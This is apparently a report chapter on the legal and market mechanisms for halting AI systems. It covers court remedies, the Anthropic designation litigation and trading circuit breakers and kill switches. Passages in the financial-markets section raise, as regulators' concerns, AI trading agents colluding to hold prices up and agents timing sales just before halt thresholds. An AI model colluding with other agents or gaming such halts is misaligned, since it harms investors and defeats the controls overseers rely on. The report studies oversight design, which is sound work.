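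On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is not legally enforceable. An auditor might persuade a company to stop a dangerous system, but if the company refused, the government would need some other power to compel it.

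The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation, but Trump can still veto it. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat supported a shutdown bill, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract majorities that large, though he is less sure about them than about measures against model theft. Lieu and Kennedy would have to reintroduce their bills in January.

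A federal law could also end California's plan. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains its own emergency shutdown authority. According to an initial reading in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the act would put a Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement and permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules. California could not step in if that official did not want to use the shutdown power.

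## Courts: injunctions, review and remedies

Officials who use an emergency shutdown power often have to justify doing so to a judge later. A court can also halt a disruption by ordering a public body to stop using a system. Courts are better placed than most other holders of halting powers to undo the effects, because they can void wrong decisions and order repayment. But a court can't open a case until somebody sues.

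### What a court can order

Suppose a benefits agency's AI system is refusing valid claims. Depending on the country and the case, a court might use any of these remedies:

- **Injunction.** The court orders the agency to stop using the system. An interim or preliminary injunction does this while the case is still under way.
- **Stay.** The court suspends the legal effect of a government decision until judges have reviewed it.
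- **Declaration.** The court states that the system or its decisions are unlawful. A declaration doesn't order anyone to act, but governments usually comply.
- **Quashing or vacating.** The court voids a decision, and the agency normally has to decide the claim again.
- **Repayment or damages.** The court orders the agency to return money it took, or to compensate people for other losses.

The same remedies work against a government that has shut an AI system down unlawfully.

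The preliminary injunction is the most important remedy in an emergency. In US federal courts, claimants have to show that they will probably win the case and probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Lost money alone is usually not irreparable, since the agency can pay it later. A claimant about to lose her home has a much better chance of showing irreparable harm.

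An injunction may protect only the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court restricted federal judges' power to issue injunctions that cover everyone affected by a policy. Claimants can still bring a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint, but they first have to persuade a judge that their cases are similar enough.

In 2017 an Arkansas state judge temporarily stopped officials from applying a new algorithm to a group of disabled people whose hours of home care it had cut. The judge did not stop its wider use until May 2018, after finding that the state had failed to give the public proper notice of the change. That ruling rested on procedure, so the judge did not have to decide whether the algorithm assessed people accurately.

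### A claimant, a defendant and evidence

A claimant needs standing, which usually means that the AI system has directly harmed them or is about to. Someone who receives a refusal letter may not know that software wrote it, or that thousands of others received the same letter. Some countries, including the Netherlands, let organisations sue in the public interest, so a case can go ahead even if no victim has the time and money to bring it.

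The defendant has to be within the court's reach. That is easy for a domestic agency and hard for an anonymous operator abroad, though a court can sometimes act on something the operator depends on. In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people for using stolen customer keys to generate harmful images with AI models on its cloud. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Two months later Microsoft named several of the defendants, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, where an American judge could not easily have made them stop.

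Evidence is often the hardest requirement to meet, because the agency or its supplier has the records. The EU's Court of Justice made access somewhat easier in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people in that position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

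### Robodebt: four years to a halt

From July 2015, Australia's welfare agency looked for overpaid benefits by income averaging. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. From 2016 it automated most of the process, and people who couldn't disprove a discrepancy received a debt notice.

Suppose a student worked for half the year, earned A$26,000, and correctly claimed a benefit for the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year would give A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income the whole time she was on the benefit.

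Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government neither appealed nor changed the system.

Madeleine Masterton challenged the method in the Federal Court in February 2019. The agency recalculated her debt as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Deanna Amato sued that June, and the agency cancelled most of her debt too. But it had already taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 and owed her interest on it, which helped her case continue.

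While defending these cases, the government asked for advice from its Solicitor-General, who concluded that the method was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone on November 19, 2019. Eight days later, before any judge had held a trial on the scheme, the court declared with the government's agreement that Amato's debt notice was invalid because the agency had no material capable of showing that she owed the money.

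The remedies took longer. In May 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million, and began paying them that July. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement with a further A$112 million in compensation, and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission later heard from families whose relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and uncovered more evidence of what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

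### SyRI: a secret model

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, linked tax, benefits, work, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. Its legal basis dated from 2014, and the government used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods of a few cities. Civil-society groups sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

The Dutch state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that disclosure could let people adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court therefore couldn't check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. In February 2020 it ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights because it was too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. The court declared that the provisions had no binding effect, and the government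 did not appeal.

The claimants won without having to prove that the system had wrongly accused anyone. Secrecy counted against the state, which is encouraging for anyone challenging an AI system that even its owner can't fully explain. But the claimants challenged the legislation rather than individual decisions, so the case produced no compensation.

### MiDAS: nine years to a settlement

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. When an employer's records seemed to conflict with a claim, the software could send a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many former claimants no longer checked. If nobody replied within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without human review. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state seized wages and tax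 refunds to collect it. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

Michigan stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, while a federal lawsuit was under way. Grant Bauserman and others sued for compensation in the state courts the following month. Lower-court judges and the Michigan Supreme Court then spent years on two legal questions:

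- **Was the claim too late?** State law gave claimants six months to act. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period began when the state took their money, rather than when it sent the notice.
- **Could they get damages from the state at all?** In 2022 the court ruled by four votes to three that people could sue the state for money when it violated their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond.

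The parties announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024.

| System | Harm or legal basis begins | Key lawsuit | Halt | First harm to halt | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | *Amato*, June 2019 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | Mass refunds from July 2020, five years after the start |
| SyRI | 2014 | March 2018 | February 2020 | Up to 6 years | Legal basis struck down; no compensation |
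| MiDAS | October 2013 | *Bauserman*, September 2015 | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months | Settlement in October 2022, nine years after the start |

In Australia and Michigan, the agencies stopped before a judge ordered them to. The lawsuits added pressure, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the decisions, particularly in Michigan, where officials were also facing complaints from claimants and their lawyers.

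### Old software, new AI

These systems were mostly rule-based or statistical. Robodebt relied on simple division, MiDAS followed rules its designers had written, and SyRI used a risk model that the judges never saw. None was a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.

Cases about older automated systems are still the best evidence available, because agencies haven't used language models for long and litigation about large automated decisions takes years. The legal questions also carry over well, since a judge can ask whether an agency had proof that a person owed money, or whether that person had a fair chance to respond, whatever software the agency used.

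Proving the fault may be harder with newer AI. Masterton and Amato could use their own payslips to show the flaw in averaging. But a language model might refuse one claim and approve an almost identical one, and nobody reading either decision could say why. To show a pattern, a claimant would need hundreds of decisions or permission to test the system with sample claims.

No court is publicly known to have halted a benefits system built on a language model. The closest American case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, which cancelled more than a thousand grants in April 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency had used ChatGPT to help judge which grants related to diversity. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to Authors Guild members. She ruled on free speech grounds, so her ruling did not depend on whether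 ChatGPT had classified the grants accurately.

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew or replaced their own rulings because their staff had used AI tools and the published text contained serious errors. They acted within weeks because the lawyers in each case spotted the errors and the judges could correct them without anyone's permission.

### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026, judges had to decide whether the US government could order its agencies and contractors to stop using an AI model. Anthropic's contract terms barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

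On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

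On February 27 President Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also told his department to make the designation, which it did on March 3. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave it 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

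Many civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and Treasury removed it within a week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 told employees to work out what depended on it. A planned halt would identify those dependencies first. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

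Claude had not malfunctioned. Anthropic had offered to help the military move to another supplier, so the government had a simple way to stop using Claude without punishing the company.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. Anthropic challenged the designation under this section and the two social media orders in the federal district court in San Francisco.

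Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government argued in San Francisco that the posts had no legal force and so could not be causing irreparable harm, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, but agencies had treated them as orders. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against both posts and the Section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the military was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to the Associated Press' *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon's 'Orwellian notion'* (2026).

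Lin (2026) restored the situation as it stood on February 27 but left the Defense Department free to choose other AI suppliers by lawful means. She also delayed the injunction for seven days to let the government ask a higher court to intervene. The government appealed on April 2 but did not request an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal while they waited for the D.C. Circuit.

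The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports. It agreed to hear the case quickly and set oral argument for May 19, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

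Within two weeks, one court blocked a designation and another left a very similar one in force. MeriTalk reported that contractors still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

### Lin's judgment of August 27

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties, and exceeded its powers under Section 3252. She rejected a claim about the president's constitutional powers, as well as claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

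The evidence for the designation was thin. It came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had led the contract talks, although the regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* notes that officials had produced almost all the supporting record within two days. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

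Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the military's systems, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To make changes, it has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. The department could still halt these copies of Claude.

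### The D.C. Circuit's judgment of September 25

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority focused on what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably have reached a different result under Section 3252, because that section's references to adversaries and subversion imply hostile intent.

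On other points, the two courts disagreed directly. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit saw a failed contract negotiation and no causal link to Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that urgency justified acting before giving the company a hearing, while Lin had found no urgency that would excuse doing so.

Lin's reading of the motive seems more convincing, because the government's memorandum cited the company's hostility "through the press" as a reason for the designation. But the majority reasonably replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government business, and that the conflict began only when it refused the new contract terms.

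Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the statute do. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

The majority's reading could also discourage developers from building shutdown controls. The National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay could be a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to cut off users. A developer that complied could give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it under supply-chain law. Congress could prevent this by stating that a legally required shutdown control does not count as a supply-chain risk.

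On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

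### What the split meant in practice

| Government measure | Result in court |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude | Blocked from April 2; Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked from April 2; Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Section 3252 designation | Blocked from April 2; Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
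| Section 4713 designation | Never suspended; upheld in September, with a rehearing petition pending |

Anthropic won against three of the four measures, but the government "only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The surviving measure was enough to keep Claude out of much defence work.

Suppose a company uses Claude to write maintenance reports for the Navy, manage its payroll and answer retail customers' questions. Lin's judgment lets it keep buying from Anthropic, but under the surviving designation it may have to stop using Claude for the Navy reports. The retail work is unaffected. The payroll is uncertain, because the usual contract clause bans the product "as part of the performance of the contract" and payroll supports that performance only indirectly. The company might remove Claude everywhere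 to avoid the risk, as the National Law Review expects some contractors to do. A ban limited to defence work would then affect the company almost as much as the wider ban Lin struck down.

Winning in court also didn't return all the lost business. Before the March injunction, one of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the injunction allowed them to stay but couldn't relieve those worries.

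### How fast courts can act

Lin granted the injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and it took effect a week later. That is fast for a court, but Anthropic had advantages that few benefits claimants would have. The government had announced its decisions publicly, the government's memorandum supplied much of the evidence, and the company could afford to litigate two cases at once.

Suppose the benefits agency's system wrongly refuses 40 claims a day. If a claimant sued on the first day and got an effective injunction as quickly as Anthropic did, the system would wrongly refuse 960 claims before it was halted, compared with about 10,800 if the halt took nine months, as it did after Masterton sued over robodebt. Most of the harm in Australia occurred in the years before anyone sued, so an earlier lawsuit would have prevented more of it than a faster court would have.

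Courts can move quickly when a deadline forces them to. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, twelve days after the vote. More often, a manager or developer has to stop the system, and the court deals with the decisions the system has already made.

A court is better suited to that work because it can handle many cases together. It can declare a method unlawful, which undermines every decision that depended on it, and it can oversee a settlement for people who would never have sued. To do this, it needs records of who was affected. The first Federal Court challenge to robodebt came more than three years after the scheme began. An agency that kept logs only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted most of the evidence by then. An early court order to preserve records would therefore help even if the judge was not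 ready to stop the system.

Courts can also check a government's shutdown power, though they are most effective when the shutdown lasts for months. The Pentagon's 180-day removal period ended on September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the designation behind it was lawful. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had sued the day it received the order and won an injunction as quickly as it did in March, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before the government lifted the restrictions.

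## Financial markets: trading halts, firm-level switches and cancelled trades

A stock exchange can stop trading within seconds, whereas a judge needs a claimant, evidence and usually months before ordering a halt. The exchange's rules specify in advance which price falls trigger a halt, so nobody has to prove wrongdoing. Markets have more experience with such halts than other institutions, partly because computers have placed orders there for decades and their mistakes are expensive and public. US markets have had rules for a market-wide halt since October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

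The trading programs behind the best-known failures followed fixed rules, and few people would call them AI today. But the controls apply to every order, whatever software produced it, so they also cover orders from AI agents.

### From one order to the whole market

| Control | Holder | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (US Rule 15c3-5) | Broker | An order that breaks a price, size or credit limit | Blocks the order |
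| Kill function (EU rules known as RTS 6) | Trading firm | The firm's own decision | Cancels the firm's unexecuted orders |
| Price bands | Exchanges, automatically | One share stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Pauses that share for five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges, automatically | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | Stops all US share trading |
| Erroneous-trade rules | Exchanges | Trades at prices far from a reference price | Cancels completed trades |

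**Pre-trade limits.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because they have an unusual price or size or repeat earlier orders. The rule also covers customers who trade directly through a broker's connection. A broker can therefore block orders from a customer's AI agent without knowing which model it uses.

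**The kill function.** *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, says this doesn't require a firm to build a single button for everything. The kill function doesn't affect completed trades, so a firm may still own billions of dollars' worth of shares that its software bought by mistake.

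**Price bands.** Each US share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies the band is usually 5% either way, so a share averaging $100 can trade between $95 and $105. The band moves with the average, so it stops sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that lost 1% every five minutes could fall by more than half in a day without a pause.

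**The market-wide circuit breaker** compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., near the market's close. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's triggers would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

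These bands and thresholds were introduced after the flash crash of May 6, 2010. That afternoon, with prices already falling, one firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500. By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000, worth some $1.9 billion, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000.

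At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers placed orders during the pause. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, said the price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The exchange had reason to praise its own control, but the official report also found that prices stabilised when trading resumed.

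The pause worked because all E-Mini trading happened on one exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges, which had no common way to pause trading in a single company, and some kept falling. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger because the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down only about 9% at its lowest. According to an SEC notice, the first threshold was then a 10% fall. That late in the day, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

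As ordinary buyers withdrew, some orders were matched with "stub quotes", prices that dealers had posted only to satisfy a rule and never expected to trade at. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. The main indices still recovered enough to close only about 3% down, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

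### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

According to SEC testimony, the exchanges agreed after the close to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

Many other bad trades were not cancelled. In a preliminary count, the SEC (2010) found about 14,500 trades at prices that had fallen by more than 60%, and about 23,200 at prices that had fallen by between 20% and 60%. Suppose a share cost $40 at 2:40. Someone who sold it for $15 a few minutes later got it back because the price had fallen by 62.5%, but someone who sold at $17, a fall of 57.5%, permanently lost $23 a share.

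Any cut-off would have produced cases like these, but the exchanges chose theirs after the event, so nobody who bought a cheap share during the crash could know whether the purchase would stand. A buyer who had resold the share could end up owing one if the exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale. That risk discourages people from buying during a panic, when buyers are most needed. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called for uniform standards set in advance.

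Regulators changed the rules for both halting and cancelling trades. From June 2010, a 10% move in an S&P 500 share within five minutes paused trading in that share on every exchange, and in September the SEC extended the pause to more shares and some exchange-traded funds. New procedures for cancelling trades also began that September, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. They set the cut-offs in advance. In an incident affecting more than 20 shares, for example, a trade's price generally had to be at least 30% away from the reference price for the trade to be cancelled. Price bands later replaced the simpler pauses, and the thresholds for market-wide halts fell to their present levels in 2013.

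### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, showed what happens when a firm has no working switch of its own. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure:

1. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market and missed the eighth. Nobody checked.
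2. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough, and never retested it.
3. On August 1, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.
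4. When trading began, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after it had filled the originals.
5. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

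OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 worked because the earlier version was sound. Knight's staff rolled back their system before they had identified the fault, and the earlier state contained it. They would have done better to disconnect before investigating, but the SEC found that the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds.

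Rule 15c3-5 already required automatic limits of this kind, so the case changed enforcement more than the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter requirements for testing systems and reporting failures, but these cover exchanges and other market infrastructure, not ordinary brokers like Knight.

The new cancellation rules gave Knight little relief. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, those whose prices had moved at least 30%. The other trades stood, so Knight had to bear their cost and the investors on the other side could rely on them.

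### Do approaching halts speed up selling?

A published threshold can give traders a reason to sell before the market reaches it. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund has to raise cash that day. At 7% the market will close for 15 minutes, so the fund has a reason to sell immediately. If many funds do the same, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory how traders who bring their orders forward can make a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which prices also become more volatile near the threshold.

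China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm the theory. Its new breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were so close, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell quickly. The market closed early on January 4 and again on January 7, less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the breaker after four days of trading.

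The American evidence is more reassuring. IFLR's *PRIMER* records market-wide halts on March 9, 12 and 16, 2020, the first since 1997. A fourth followed on March 18. A working group from the exchanges and trading firms found little sign of a magnet effect and judged that the halts had calmed the market. Its members ran or used the system they were reviewing, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample. Still, the index did not reach the second threshold on any of those days, probably partly because of the wider gap between 7% and 13%.

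AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect if many of them learned to sell just before prices reached a halt threshold. A random threshold would make that harder, but it would remove the certainty that makes a halt easy to accept.

### Many agents with the same idea

So far, regulators are mostly warning about a future problem. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found little evidence of generative AI trading fully on its own. Firms are exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders, according to the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation in June.

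The Bank of England is most concerned about AI agents acting alike. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

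A firm's own limits are badly suited to stopping a sell-off spread across many firms. Suppose 50 firms use agents built on the same model, and each firm limits its sales to $50 million an hour. A false news story leads each firm's agents to sell $20 million of the same shares. No firm breaks its limit or sees anything odd in its own accounts, but together they have sold $1 billion. Only the exchange can see the total, so its price band has to stop the selling.

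Kill switches could make such an episode worse. Many trading firms make money by standing ready to buy and sell all day. If they all cancelled their orders at once, sellers would find few buyers and prices would fall further, as they did in 2010. The Bank is exploring trading kill switches, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch would have to distinguish agents that are dumping shares from those still buying.

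Committee member Jonathan Hall also raised the concern that agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Circuit breakers wouldn't help if agents kept prices slightly too high for months, because only a sudden price move triggers them.

The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come before new rules, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. That is reasonable while few AI agents trade on their own, but markets tend to get controls after an accident, as happened with the flash crash.

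The FSB went further in its final guidance of October 15, advising firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A bank might require approval for any trade above $5 million, for example. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB warns in the final report that an agent's actions can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm would therefore have to review its triggers whenever it altered the agent.

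People can't approve every order in a fast market. A person taking 30 seconds per order can review 120 an hour, while Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second. The June draft accepted that people can't monitor every agent continuously, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Human approval therefore suits large, rare decisions, with automatic limits for the rest.

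### Powers over suppliers

The FSB's guidance isn't binding, and securities regulators have so far concentrated on supervision. Their international body, IOSCO, issued an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026, according to a letter from the industry group GFMA (2026). National regulators do have powers over banks, brokers and exchanges. For instance, the SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days. National regulators have less power over the companies that supply the models and computing.

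The FSB (2025) examined this dependence in October 2025, including how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. Bailey later warned the G20 that cyber disruption can spread between countries through shared technology providers (TechRadar, *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities designate critical technology suppliers to finance. The authorities can then demand information from these suppliers, inspect their premises and make recommendations. They can't order a supplier to switch off a model, but as a last resort a national regulator can make banks suspend their use of the service. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist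 AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Once the UK Treasury has designated a supplier as critical, British regulators can give it directions and, if it breaks their rules, restrict the services it provides to financial firms. US banking regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but the SEC has no comparable general power over technology suppliers.

Closing a data centre may not halt the trading, because financial firms build their systems to move to another site when one fails. The closure could also interrupt settlement and risk systems on the same infrastructure, as A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out. Rejecting the agent's orders at the exchange avoids both problems.

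### What other institutions lack

Four features make the market arrangement work. Thresholds are fixed in advance, so nobody has to argue about them in a crisis. Every order has to pass through an exchange or another regulated venue, whose operator can refuse it. The venues keep a detailed record of every order and trade. Finally, the rules for reversing trades apply before settlement, when shares and money change hands. In US markets, settlement is normally one business day after the trade. The exchanges can therefore cancel a trade without recovering money that somebody has already spent.

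| Setting | Threshold fixed in advance | Operator that can stop it | Record | Rules for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-traded shares | Yes | The exchanges, acting together | Detailed and shared with regulators | Cancellation, with set cut-offs |
| Banking services, such as loan decisions | Rarely | Each bank, for its own system | Each bank's own files | Complaints and compensation, case by case |
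| Payments outside exchanges | Limits on single payments or accounts | Each bank, and sometimes the payment network | Split between banks | Often depends on the recipient's bank |
| Decentralised finance | Only if its programmers included one | Often nobody | Public and nearly complete | Usually none |
| A benefits agency | Rarely | The agency | Case files | Appeals, usually one at a time |

Payments are harder to halt than trades because a bank sees only its own part of the payment chain, and an instant payment settles within seconds. Compensating the victim can partly substitute for reversing the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most victims who were tricked into sending a payment, though the thief may still keep the money.

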